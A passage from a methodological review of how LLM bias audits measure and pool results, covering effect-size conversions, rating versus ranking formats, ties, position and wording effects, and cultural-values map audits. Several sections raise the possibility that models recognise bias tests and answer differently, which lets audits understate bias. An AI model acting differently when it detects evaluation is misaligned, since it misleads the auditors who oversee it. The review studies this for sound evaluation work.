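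Even two odds ratios from the same data can differ. In the hypothetical audit of 1,000 matched pairs described earlier, the model accepted 36% of group A and 34% of group B, which gives an odds ratio of 1.09. An analyst who used only the pairs in which the model accepted one applicant and rejected the other would divide the 60 pairs that favored group A by the 40 that favored group B and get 1.5. Both calculations are valid, but the first compares the groups as a whole and the second compares applicants within pairs. Pooling them as if they were the same measure would make the results appear to disagree when they don't.

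Ratings need a different measure, the standardised difference, which is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. It makes results on a scale from 1 to 5 comparable with results on a scale from 0 to 100, but it also depends on how much a model's ratings vary. A difference of 2 points on a 100-point scale is 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 10, but 0.4 if it is 5.

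There is also a standard formula for converting odds ratios to standardised differences:

standardised difference ≈ (√3 / π) × ln(odds ratio) ≈ 0.55 × ln(odds ratio)

The formula converts the odds ratios in the table to about 0.26 and 0.11. It assumes that each yes or no depends on whether a hidden rating passes a cutoff, and that the two groups' ratings have the same bell-like distribution except that one is shifted upwards. If so, the same group should be ahead at every cutoff. But in Gaebler and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5's ratings of real applicants put different groups ahead at different cutoffs, and converting those results would hide the reversal.

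Other results have no useful equivalent in decisions:

- **Association scores.** *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common one, which adds the share of stereotypical pairings in each of two categories and subtracts 1. In an example from Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 paired five of seven science subjects with boys and five of seven humanities subjects with girls. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, which says nothing about how many girls it would reject for a physics course.
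- **Benchmark scores.** If a model answers 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly, that figure alone does not show which group its mistakes harm.
- **Keyword counts.** Gemma's summaries used about 5% more physical health terms for men than for women, but 18 of the 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. The size of the bias depends on which words the researcher counts.
- **Map positions.** These are the distances between models and countries on the cultural map described earlier.

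An analyst could still express many of these results in standard deviations, since the calculation needs only two averages and a measure of spread. Lee and Lai did this for reasoning length, and o3-mini's results on the three race tests ranged from 0.64 to 0.72 standard deviations. Gaebler and colleagues also used standard deviations, but for hiring ratings. An average of the two sets of results would not describe either hiring or reasoning.

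Another option is to compare how audits rank models. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, but their results show that rankings can conflict too. They tested five models for nationality bias in three ways. Llama 3.1 8B came last on a question-answering benchmark, second when another model judged its answers, and third on a measure of tone. Five models is a small sample, and the judge was one of them. Still, comparing rankings would help only if the methods ranked models by the same quality.

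### What counts as unbiased?

Llama scored low on the benchmark partly because it was cautious. In one question, someone invites a British friend and an Iranian friend to an event and complains that "the other one", meaning the British friend, was rude. Asked who the rude guest was, Llama replied "Not answerable", which the benchmark marks as wrong. Berrayana and colleagues point out that the answer is defensible, because being rude once doesn't make someone a rude person. The benchmark tests accuracy, while the other two methods tend to favour models that avoid generalising about groups.

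An auditor can compare a model with at least three baselines, including equal treatment of groups, the correct answer, and the behaviour of a human population. These baselines can give opposite results. Suppose 80% of the workers in an occupation are women, and a model writes stories in which 65% of those workers are women. The model overrepresents women by 15 percentage points compared with an even split, but underrepresents them by 15 points compared with the real workforce. Choosing between these baselines requires a judgement about whether stories should reflect the workforce or avoid reinforcing its imbalances.

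Lum and colleagues' three measures show how much this choice matters, even when all the data come from the same stories. They used 20 occupations with mostly male workers and 20 with mostly female workers. Skew is the share of male characters minus the share of female characters, averaged across occupations. Neutrality is the same calculation but ignores the sign of each difference before averaging, so a higher score means less balance. The stereotype measure subtracts the share of characters who go against the stereotype from the share who match it. Three imaginary models would score as follows:

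| What the model writes | Skew | Neutrality | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of men and women in every occupation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only men in mostly male occupations, only women in the rest | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only women in every occupation | −1 | 1 | 0 |

An audit that reported only skew would find no bias in a model that followed every stereotype, while the stereotype measure alone would miss the bias in a model that never wrote about men.

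The direction of a bias can also depend on what the auditor thinks is good for people. Gemma's summaries were more negative in tone about men, partly because they said more about men's illnesses. An auditor studying tone might conclude that the model was biased against men, but one studying access to care might conclude that it was biased against women, because care services allocate help according to need. Tone is also difficult to measure. The results of the two tools that Rickman used had a correlation of only 0.09, and for an older model, BART, their results were in opposite directions.

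Auditors of cultural values usually use a population as the baseline, but they can choose from many. A model cannot match every country at once, and moving closer to one may take it further from another. Matching a population can also conflict with accuracy. One paper in Bhandari's review considers a medical model biased when it recommends Western treatments and omits traditional African remedies. An auditor who checks only whether a treatment works might mark some of the same answers as correct.

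### Can a broad question justify pooling?

A common objection to meta-analysis is that it combines things that are too different. Deeks and colleagues accept the usual reply, which is that different things can be averaged if the question covers all of them, as a question about fruit covers both apples and oranges.

Audits of a model's decisions can often be combined even when their settings differ. A regulator might want to know how much a Black-sounding name changes a model's decisions about jobs, loans and housing. In each setting, the model grants or refuses something to otherwise identical people, and the sign of the gap means the same thing. A pooled estimate would answer the regulator's question if it came with the range of effects across settings.

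The case for combining audits is much weaker when they measure different kinds of bias. Bai and colleagues found a moderate to strong association between "black" and unpleasant words in seven models, including GPT-3.5. Huijzer and Chen found that GPT-3.5 was more likely to approve requests from people it was told were African-American. If a review put the two results on one scale, they would partly cancel out, and the average would be wrong about both the associations and the decisions.

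Bai and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both found that models with stronger biased associations tend to make more biased decisions. This correlation does not show that a model with no biased associations would make equal decisions, or how large a gap in decisions to expect from a given association score. To estimate that gap, researchers would need to run both tests on many models and check the prediction on new ones. Until then, a review can report associations and decisions side by side, but it should pool them separately.

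Audits of the same kind of bias can still measure it differently. For example, two hiring audits may both measure decisions, but in one the model rates applicants individually and in the other it ranks them.

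## How much does the verdict depend on how the question is asked?

An auditor can ask a model to rate one applicant at a time, to accept or reject each one, to rank several together, or to divide money among them. Lukk suspected that earlier audits disagreed partly because they used different formats, and built FairFund-Bench to test this by giving the same models the same material in several formats.

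### The same requests in three formats

Lukk wrote short appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education costs, basing their length and content on about 1.3 million campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. The appeals covered 15 situations, each with five explanations of the need, ranging from no explanation to a drinking problem. Lukk wrote a version of each for four races and two genders, making 600 requests. Only the name indicated race and gender. Lukk chose names that people had rated as similarly competent and hardworking, so that a racial gap would be less likely to reflect those impressions.

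Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled the requests in three formats:

- **Rating.** The model gave a single request a priority from 1 to 5.
- **Ranking.** The model put two, four or five requests in order of priority.
- **Allocation.** The model divided $10,000 among the same sets of requests.

Some of these sets, or bundles, made the comparison obvious. In a "transparent" race bundle, four requests were identical except for the name. In a "disguised" bundle, each name came with a different situation, so a Black claimant might have a broken-down car while a White claimant had lost a job. A single disguised bundle cannot reveal bias, because one claimant may have the more urgent need. Lukk therefore rotated the names so that, across all the bundles, each race appeared equally often with each situation and in each position, which cancels out the differences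 in need.

The table compares each minority group with White claimants. Positive figures favour the minority group, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to +0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

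When models rated requests one at a time, they slightly favoured Asian, Black and Hispanic claimants over White ones. When they ranked requests together, the advantage disappeared for Black claimants, clearly reversed for Asian claimants, and may have reversed for Hispanic claimants. All these effects are small. A gap of 0.067 positions would result if Asian and White claimants came out level in 14 bundles and the Asian claimant finished one place lower in the fifteenth.

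The allocation results depended heavily on how obvious the comparison was. When transparent bundles varied race or gender, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. Grok 4.20 was the main exception and split the money equally in only about a third of these bundles when they varied race. In disguised bundles, the median model split the money equally only 2% of the time for race and 28% for gender. The average racial gap rose from $36 in transparent bundles to $121 in disguised ones, about 5% of the $2,500 each person would get in an equal split. The gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

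Part of that increase could be noise. Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, ignoring its direction, and random error raises such an average. If each model's gap had a standard error of $100, unbiased models would still show an average gap of about $80. Random error is also likely to be larger in disguised bundles, where the amounts vary with the situation, than in transparent ones, where most models gave everyone the same amount.

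Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splitting. Models may recognise a bias test, they may have learned to respond carefully to prompts that resemble one, or they may be right to treat people equally when only their names differ. He notes that models rarely split the money equally (in a median of 3% of bundles) when otherwise identical requests gave different causes for the need. On average, claimants whose problems had an outside cause received $469 more than those whose own choices had caused them. But the cause of someone's need is arguably relevant to how much help they should get, so a better comparison would vary something irrelevant, such as a hobby.

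### A test in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) made that comparison as part of a larger test of whether Lukk's reversal occurs outside charitable aid. They took 12 invented cases each for hiring, lending and medical triage from a public dataset and combined every case with the 40 names Lukk had used. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated each case from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked cases in groups of four. They made 40,726 requests, including follow-up tests.

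Vohra and Ravikiran decided before collecting any data that their main test would be whether the gap between Black and White job applicants changed direction between rating and ranking. The gap did not change direction, and it differed by 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats (95% confidence interval −0.15 to +0.17).

Vohra and Ravikiran also planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three areas and three formats. If no gaps existed, about two would still reach the usual 5% significance level by chance. They therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when a study runs many tests. After the correction, none of the 36 results was significant.

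Some of the gaps may still be real. Models rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones (0.002 to 0.092), and Black loan applicants 0.045 points higher (0.016 to 0.074). If there were no gap in lending, a result at least this extreme would occur in about one in 400 studies. To pass the correction on its own, the result would have had to be rarer than about one in 700.

The two experiments' results on ratings agree better than their conclusions suggest. The hiring estimate of +0.047 is about half of Lukk's +0.09, but each has a standard error of about 0.023, so the difference of 0.043 (standard error 0.033) could easily be due to chance.

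### How large a gap could the study have missed?

A study may find no significant gap because there isn't one, or because it has too little data. An equivalence test helps tell these two cases apart. The researcher fixes a margin in advance and tests whether the data rule out a gap that large or larger in either direction. At the usual 5% level, the test succeeds if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

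Vohra and Ravikiran used two gaps that Lukk had published, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking positions, as their margins. The table shows their results for Black and White job applicants. Positive figures favour Black applicants.

| Format | Estimate | Largest gap the data allow | Margin | Gap of that size ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.047 | 0.084 | 0.090 | Yes |
| Ranking, 150 bundles | +0.03 | 0.174 | 0.067 | No |
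| Ranking, 750 bundles | +0.008 | 0.052 | 0.067 | Yes |

The third column gives whichever end of the 90% interval is further from zero. For the 750 bundles, it is 0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 ≈ 0.052. The first 150 bundles were too few to rule out the published ranking gap, so Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 more after seeing the result, and disclosed this. They did not extend the lending and triage rankings, which could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions, respectively, and so could have missed a penalty as large as Lukk's.

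Even in hiring, the ranking result does not directly contradict Lukk. The margin of 0.067 comes from his result for Asian claimants, but the equivalence test compares Black and White applicants, between whom he found no ranking gap. The main test also concerned Black applicants. For Asian job applicants, the difference between rating and ranking was −0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.29 to +0.24). Lukk's reversal for Asian claimants, roughly 0.1 standard deviations, is well inside that interval.

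Vohra and Ravikiran also added artificial gaps of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis would find them. It estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, one of 0.25 as 0.19, and one of 0.10 as 0.08. The interval for the smallest gap ran from −0.07 to +0.22, so a researcher who did not know about that gap could not have been confident that it existed. The analysis can therefore find large gaps but may miss gaps as small as those in dispute. The check does not test whether the prompts would bring out a model's bias in the first place.

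Finally, Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's original aid requests to their five models. The models rated Black claimants 0.193 points higher than White ones and ranked Asian claimants 0.064 positions lower. Both results are in the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that something in the aid requests produces the reversal, though they call this a conjecture.

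### Does it matter whether models can declare a tie?

Lukk told models to put the requests in strict order. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, arguing that a model forced to rank identical applications must answer arbitrarily, based mainly on the order in which the applications appear. They did not run a version without ties, so their results don't show what a strict order would have produced.

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested the effect of allowing ties, using 620 résumés created for professional jobs in Sydney. Versions of the same résumé differed only in a section on interests and community activities, which could suggest an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download) compared the résumés in pairs. When the models had to choose, they overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first, and the selection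 rate for minority candidates appeared to be 0.39 times the Anglo rate. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the disparity disappeared. When the models scored résumés individually, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, and it does exaggerate how differently the models assessed the candidates. But an employer with one vacancy and two equally good applicants has to choose one, and a slight preference in the model could decide every such case. So whether an audit should allow ties depends on whether the employer can accept them.

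Ties probably don't explain why Lukk found a ranking penalty and Vohra and Ravikiran did not. Models ranked claimants as tied in none of Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised bundles, where ties were allowed, and in only 0.06% of Lukk's disguised race bundles, where ties broke the rules. Yet Vohra and Ravikiran calculate from Lukk's data that the penalty for Asian claimants was larger in disguised bundles (0.075 positions) than in transparent ones (0.050).

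Differences in the quality of the applications are a more likely explanation. Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised bundles combined applicants of four quality levels, while Lukk tried to make his situations interchangeable. If one applicant is clearly better than another, a name is unlikely to change their order. Neither experiment varied quality separately, so this explanation remains untested.

The transparent bundles also help explain Lukk's equal splits. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested tied the applicants in every bundle where only race differed, but also in every bundle where only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. This suggests that the models treated any applicants equally who were equal in relevant respects. Recognising the test could still have played a part, since the models, when asked what these requests were for, described both kinds as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

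Even the answers to that question depended on its format. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of five options, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised bundles. They also chose it for 74% of the placebo bundles, which had the same structure but no demographic difference. When the models answered in their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised bundles and 5% of the placebo bundles as bias tests.

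Even if ranking produces penalties that rating does not, this cannot explain most of the disagreement among the eight earlier audits that Lukk lists. Six of them had results with a clear direction, and those six split four to two even though all of them presented one case at a time.

### Where an applicant appears in the list

In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, being listed first mattered about as much as any demographic difference. It improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects is too uncertain to say which is larger.

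Other models are far more sensitive to order. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers, along with several ordinary language models. Swapping two answer options changed between 0% and 72.6% of choices, depending on the model.

In another of their tests, models judged which of two sentences was more stereotypical. The probability of picking the stereotypical sentence could be 1.00 when it came first but 0.005 when it came second. The average of the two is about 0.5, the same score a model with no preference would get.

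If group A always comes first, a model's preference for the first position will look like a preference for group A. An auditor can prevent this by giving every group each position equally often, as Lukk and Vohra and Ravikiran did. Position then adds random error but doesn't shift the average gap between groups.

### A wording effect that disappeared

Vohra and Ravikiran also repeated their hiring ratings with two rewordings of the instructions. With one rewording, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants, although they had scored slightly higher with the original wording.

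The cause was the choice of applications. The main experiment had combined every name with every application, but this smaller one used only some of the combinations and assigned Black names to weaker applications. With the original wording, the applications given Black names in the smaller experiment had averaged 2.96 points, and those given White names had averaged 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01 points (−0.07 to +0.06). In a rerun where every group had the same mix of applications, the effect was +0.01 points.

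A reviewer who accepted the −0.32 estimate would have added a large and entirely false result to the meta-analysis. The reviewer could not have detected the problem from the confidence interval, −0.42 to −0.22, because a standard error measures random error, not design flaws.

### Prompts that look like tests

Larger changes to a prompt can alter the answers considerably. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models prompts about a person with a physical feature, such as a moustache or long hair. They measured how likely each model was to call the person "he", "she" or "they". Some versions of the prompt added an instruction, some mentioned gender, and some did both.

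They measured the change between versions on a scale from 0, where the probabilities of the three pronouns stay the same, to 1, where they don't overlap at all. The average change was about 0.5 for most models. Mentioning gender generally had a larger effect than adding an instruction. Across the changes, "he" tended to become less likely and "they" more likely.

Some of the prompts changed more than whether the question looked like a test. In the multiple-choice prompts that Gao and Kreiss print, the version that doesn't mention gender offers "he" and "she", while the version that mentions gender offers "he" and "they". The change in options alone could move answers towards "they".

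Gao and Kreiss's changes to earlier bias tests are more convincing. In one test, they added only the words "Gender Bias Test:" before each question. The bias score of Google's Flan-T5-large fell from 0.42 to −0.10, reversing the direction of the bias, and the larger Flan-T5-xl's score fell from 0.85 to 0.24. The models may simply have learned that texts about gender bias use more neutral language, so Gao and Kreiss do not conclude that the models detected the test.

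If an audit's prompts resemble a bias test, its results may therefore understate the bias in ordinary use. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings* found something similar in hiring:

 adding details about a real company, Meta, to a yes-or-no hiring prompt produced racial gaps of 6% to 9% in Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. In this 2025 study, four open models had shown gaps of less than 2% with simple prompts, but developed substantial ones when the prompts included company details. The gaps disappeared when the models from the large companies reasoned step by step before deciding, and returned when the prompt also demanded a highly selective choice.

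The wording of the job advertisement can also affect the verdict. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models favoured non-White candidates when advertisements used inclusive language, but disadvantaged them when advertisements used coded language about cultural fit. Results also vary with how the auditor signals a person's group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals for the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of the bias.

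### Choosing, rating or writing an answer

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models on 360 questions about gender from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, in three answer formats. The models chose from a list, rated their agreement with a statement, or answered freely.

Half of the questions were ambiguous, so the right answer to those was that nobody could tell. The table shows their bias scores, which run from +100 (the model always gave the stereotypical answer) to −100 (it always gave the opposite one).

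| Model | Choice from a list | Agreement rating | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +16.4 | +2.8 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +15.7 | +2.5 | +7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +10.8 | −0.1 | +9.2 |

Mistral had the highest bias score of the three models when choosing from a list (16.4) and the lowest when answering freely (1.4). The main reason is that it declined to pick anyone in 97.5% of its free answers, compared with 63.5% of its choices from a list. The score is the share of answers that pick someone, multiplied by how strongly those answers lean towards the stereotype. Dividing the score by that share gives a lean of about 45 for choices from a list (16.4/0.365) and 56 for free answers (1.4/0.025). Mistral picked someone much less often when answering freely, but there is no sign that it relied less on stereotypes when it did. Another model classified the free answers, and its occasional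 mistakes could also have lowered their scores.

Gemma's score of −0.1 for agreement ratings is misleading in a different way. About 24% of its ratings strongly supported the stereotype, but equally strong ratings in the other direction cancelled them out.

The order of the options also mattered. On questions that used labels such as "man" and "woman", Mistral's score ranged from +7.4 to +30.7 depending on the order. All three models are small, and larger ones may be less sensitive.

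### What this means for combining audits

*Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) found that changing the prompt could change which models looked most biased, and recommended using a variety of prompts. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) later measured how much a single prompt can mislead. It presented eight models with 200 stereotypical statements, using 401 prompt templates that varied the task, role, perspective, tone and wording. It then used the average over 360 of these templates as a reference and simulated small audits with 200 responses per model.

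Audits that used a single template missed the reference by 10.63 points on average, compared with 1.86 points for audits that spread the same number of responses at random across the templates. The single-template audits also put pairs of models in the wrong order 20.6% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the spread audits. The reference is only an average over the prompts that Gan and colleagues chose, but the comparison shows that using more prompts can improve an audit even when the number of responses stays the same.

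Minor rewording probably accounts for only part of the error. In a separate test, answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three wordings with the same meaning, but also in 6.3% when the identical prompt was repeated three times. Changing the task had a clearer effect. Across four types of task, 9 of the 28 possible pairs of models switched order.

An audit's standard error normally leaves out this variation. Suppose that a model's true gap varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of σ, and that an auditor chooses k prompts at random. The standard error for the average gap across prompts is then:

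√(SE² + σ²/k)

Here, SE is the error from using a limited number of cases. If SE is 0.5 percentage points and σ is 2 points, the full standard error is about 2.1 points with one prompt and 0.7 points with 20. Adding cases reduces only SE, so a single-prompt audit would have a standard error of about 2 points even with a very large number of cases. If such an audit reports a standard error of 0.5 points, that figure is accurate for the prompt it used but understates the uncertainty about the model.

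A random-effects meta-analysis would count this variation as part of tau, the spread of true effects between studies. But if each study uses one prompt, the analyst cannot tell whether two studies got different results because of their prompts or because of their models, names or cases. Audits that ask models survey questions have the same problem.

Reviewers should therefore record each audit's format, which may explain why results differ, including how many cases the model saw at once, whether it could declare a tie, and whether each group took a turn in each position. With enough audits, they could test the effect of format with meta-regression, which relates studies' results to their features. Experiments that give the same models the same material in several formats provide better evidence, because only the format changes.

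Some differences between formats are also worth preserving. Averaging over equivalent wordings makes sense because an employer is unlikely to care which one an auditor used. But rating and ranking are different uses of a model, so a charity that rates requests one at a time needs a different estimate from one that ranks them.

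## Can audits of cultural values be pooled?

Most values-survey audits report a model's position on a cultural map or its distance from a country's values. A reviewer can pool these results only if the audits use the same scale and a model's position stays roughly the same when the wording or layout of the questions changes.

### From ten answers to one point

To place a model on the map, Tao and colleagues took each of its ten answers, subtracted the average human answer and divided by the standard deviation of the human answers. They then multiplied each standardised answer by a weight, which reflects how closely the question is tied to an axis, and rescaled the total. On the axis from survival to self-expression values, the calculation is:

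position = 1.81 × Σ(weight × standardised answer) + 0.38

A respondent who gave the average answer to every question would be at 0.38. One question asks how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 1 to 10. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's average answer is 4, the standard deviation is 3 and the weight is 0.25. A model that answers 10 has a standardised answer of (10 − 4)/3 = 2, which moves it 1.81 × 0.25 × 2 ≈ 0.9 units towards self-expression. An answer of 7 would move it half as far. The difference between the two positions, 0.45 units, is as large as the distance that Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and the Netherlands, one of its closest countries.

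GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 units), GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden (0.24) and GPT-4 to Australia (0.86). All three were furthest from Jordan, at 4.10 to 5.14 units. All five models in the study leaned towards self-expression values. On the other axis, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular than average, GPT-4-turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the average.

A country's position on the map is an average over many people, so its answer to whether most people can be trusted might be 35% yes. But a model that must choose one option can only answer yes or no, so it is plotted like a single person with firm opinions and can land farther out than any country. The map also describes countries better than individuals. Its axes capture 71% of the variation between societies, according to a figure from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart quoted in *Measuring the Machine*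 (2026), compared with 39% for individual answers.

### Three assumptions

To get from survey answers to a claim that a model holds a particular culture's values, an auditor has to make some assumptions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested three of them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large:

- **Stability.** The model's answers stay much the same if the auditor changes how a question looks but not what it means.
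- **Extrapolability.** A model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will also agree with it on others.
- **Steerability.** A prompt can make the model answer as people from a given country would.

To test whether models' answers were stable, one study asked them 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the layout. It listed the options in ascending or descending order, and asked for either the number of an option or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing the layout often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data.

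That benchmark is fairly easy to exceed. On a four-point question, moving to the next option is a shift of 0.33, so a model would reach 0.114 by moving one option in the same direction on about a third of the questions. Country averages vary less because each one combines many people's answers. Still, if an auditor uses only one layout, the layout's effect can be as large as the national differences the audit is meant to detect.

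Asking for percentages may help. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked models what share of a population would choose each option. They cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which such answers correlated above 0.96 across wordings. But a correlation can stay high even if a new wording shifts every answer by the same amount, so this result does not rule out a change in a model's position.

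Khan and colleagues also tested stability indirectly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models judged 600 pairs. The researchers varied the rating scale, the role the model played, whether it compared the letters or rated them separately, and whether it had to give reasons. They tested these four changes across six cultural dimensions, and 14 of the 24 results were statistically significant. Asking for reasons shifted preferences between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to +1, but shifted preferences on power distance (acceptance of hierarchy) by only 0.015.

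To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's survey as people from 65 countries. They then grouped the countries by all six of Hofstede's dimensions, and again by fewer. Groups based on a few dimensions matched the full grouping little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the problem is not specific to language models.

*Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers gave ten models six prompts each, treated the 60 sets of answers as 60 respondents, and compared their consensus with that of people in ten countries. In the five countries with the most ethnically mixed populations, the models' consensus matched the people's on every question about religious values but on only 28% of those about economic values. An audit of religious questions alone would therefore have been a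 poor guide to the rest. The models also agreed with one another more than people did on most topics, so their 60 sets of answers carry less information than answers from 60 people would.

Khan and colleagues tested steerability by comparing the answers of models playing citizens of 15 countries with those of people who live there. The average distance between models' answers and human answers was 6.14 times the average distance between countries. With an automatically optimised prompt, the ratio was still 1.94. A country's answers were therefore usually closer to another country's than to those of a model imitating its citizens.

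Studies that use the map are more encouraging. Tao and colleagues found that naming a country in the prompt moved GPT-4o's answers closer to that country's position for 71% of countries. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland. Daryani and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in 40 countries. When they named the country, the models' answers were on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from its position, on a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre.

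These findings can all be correct. Khan and colleagues compared answers to 180 separate questions. When a study instead combines ten answers into one point, errors on different questions can cancel out. The studies also differ in their models and in how they asked for answers. Because naming a country changes the answers so much, a reviewer should pool role-played answers separately from those a model gives when the prompt names no country.

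### A preference that disappeared

In a case study, Khan and colleagues re-examined a 2025 result by Mazeika and colleagues. The original study repeatedly made GPT-4o choose between two outcomes, such as saving some number of lives in one country or another. Mazeika and colleagues concluded from these choices that the model valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

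Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another, for every pair of the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair, so all 11 countries received the same score.

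The case study's analysis differed from the original. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country the model would exchange for lives in another, while Khan and colleagues averaged ratings. A neutral answer, like a tie between job applicants, does not show what a model would do if it had to choose. But a reviewer with only the forced choices could not tell a strong preference from a slight one.

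### Is the signal larger than the noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to measure how much of a model's answer to a survey question is noise. For each of 12 models and ten questions, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here, σ_seed is the standard deviation of the model's answers across ten runs of the same prompt with different random starting points, or seeds. σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 wordings of the instructions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

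Suppose a model's answers to a question vary by 0.6 points between seeds and 0.9 points between wordings, and average answers vary by 1.2 points between models. The ratio is (0.6 + 0.9)/1.2 = 1.25, so the model fails the test on this question.

Three of the 120 model-question pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. Of the other 117 pairs, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1, and the highest was 5.56. Reliability varied widely between models. Yi-6B failed on nine of the ten questions and GPT-4o on six, while Qwen2.5-3B passed on all ten.

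The wordings were neutral, friendly ("We'd love to hear your genuine perspective") or combative ("Be direct and give your candid response") in tone. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, but Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. On average, both the friendly and combative tones moved models towards self-expression and secular values compared with the neutral tone. If many audits used a friendly tone, pooling them would not remove this effect, because the tone would shift most of their results in the same direction.

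### Weak points of the ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad add the two standard deviations, which they call a deliberately cautious choice. If the two sources of noise are independent, the usual method is to add their squares and take the square root. In the invented example, this gives √(0.6² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.08, and the ratio falls from 1.25 to 0.90, so the model passes. The same method still leaves a substantial share of the pairs in Nguyen and Ahmad's published figures above 1, about 37 of 117 (32%).

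The ratio also depends on which models are in the study. If adding a few unusual models raised the spread between models from 1.2 to 2.0 points, the ratio in the example would fall from 1.25 to 0.75, even though the model's own answers would be no more consistent.

Because the signal is the difference between models, the ratio can also be high when models give similar answers. Suppose 12 models average close to 9 on a question where people average 4. If the spread between models is 0.3 points and the total noise is 0.5, the ratio is about 1.7 and the question fails the test. The question is useless for ranking the models, but it clearly shows that all of them differ from people.

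Finally, the ratio uses the noise in a single answer, while a model's position on the map is an average over several wordings. If the 30 wordings were independent, averaging would reduce the noise in the example from 1.08 points to 1.08/√30 ≈ 0.2. The real reduction would be smaller, because wordings in the same tone tend to shift answers in the same direction. A high ratio is therefore a good reason to distrust an audit that asked each question once, but a weaker one if the audit averaged over many varied prompts.

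### A shared direction, but not a shared position

Four audits give positions on versions of the same map:

| Audit | Models placed | Survival or self-expression? | Traditional or secular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 5 | All towards self-expression | 2 secular, 1 traditional, 2 near average |
| Nguyen and Ahmad | 10 | All towards self-expression | 6 secular, 4 traditional |
| Eren and colleagues | 5 | All towards self-expression | Direction not stated |
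| Daryani and colleagues, country named | 4 | 3 too far towards self-expression, 1 accurate | 3 too traditional, 1 too secular |

The third audit, *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026), repeated Tao and colleagues' method on five open-weight models. Only GPT-4o appears in more than one of the first three audits, so together they tested 19 different models with prompts that named no country. All 19 fell on the self-expression side.

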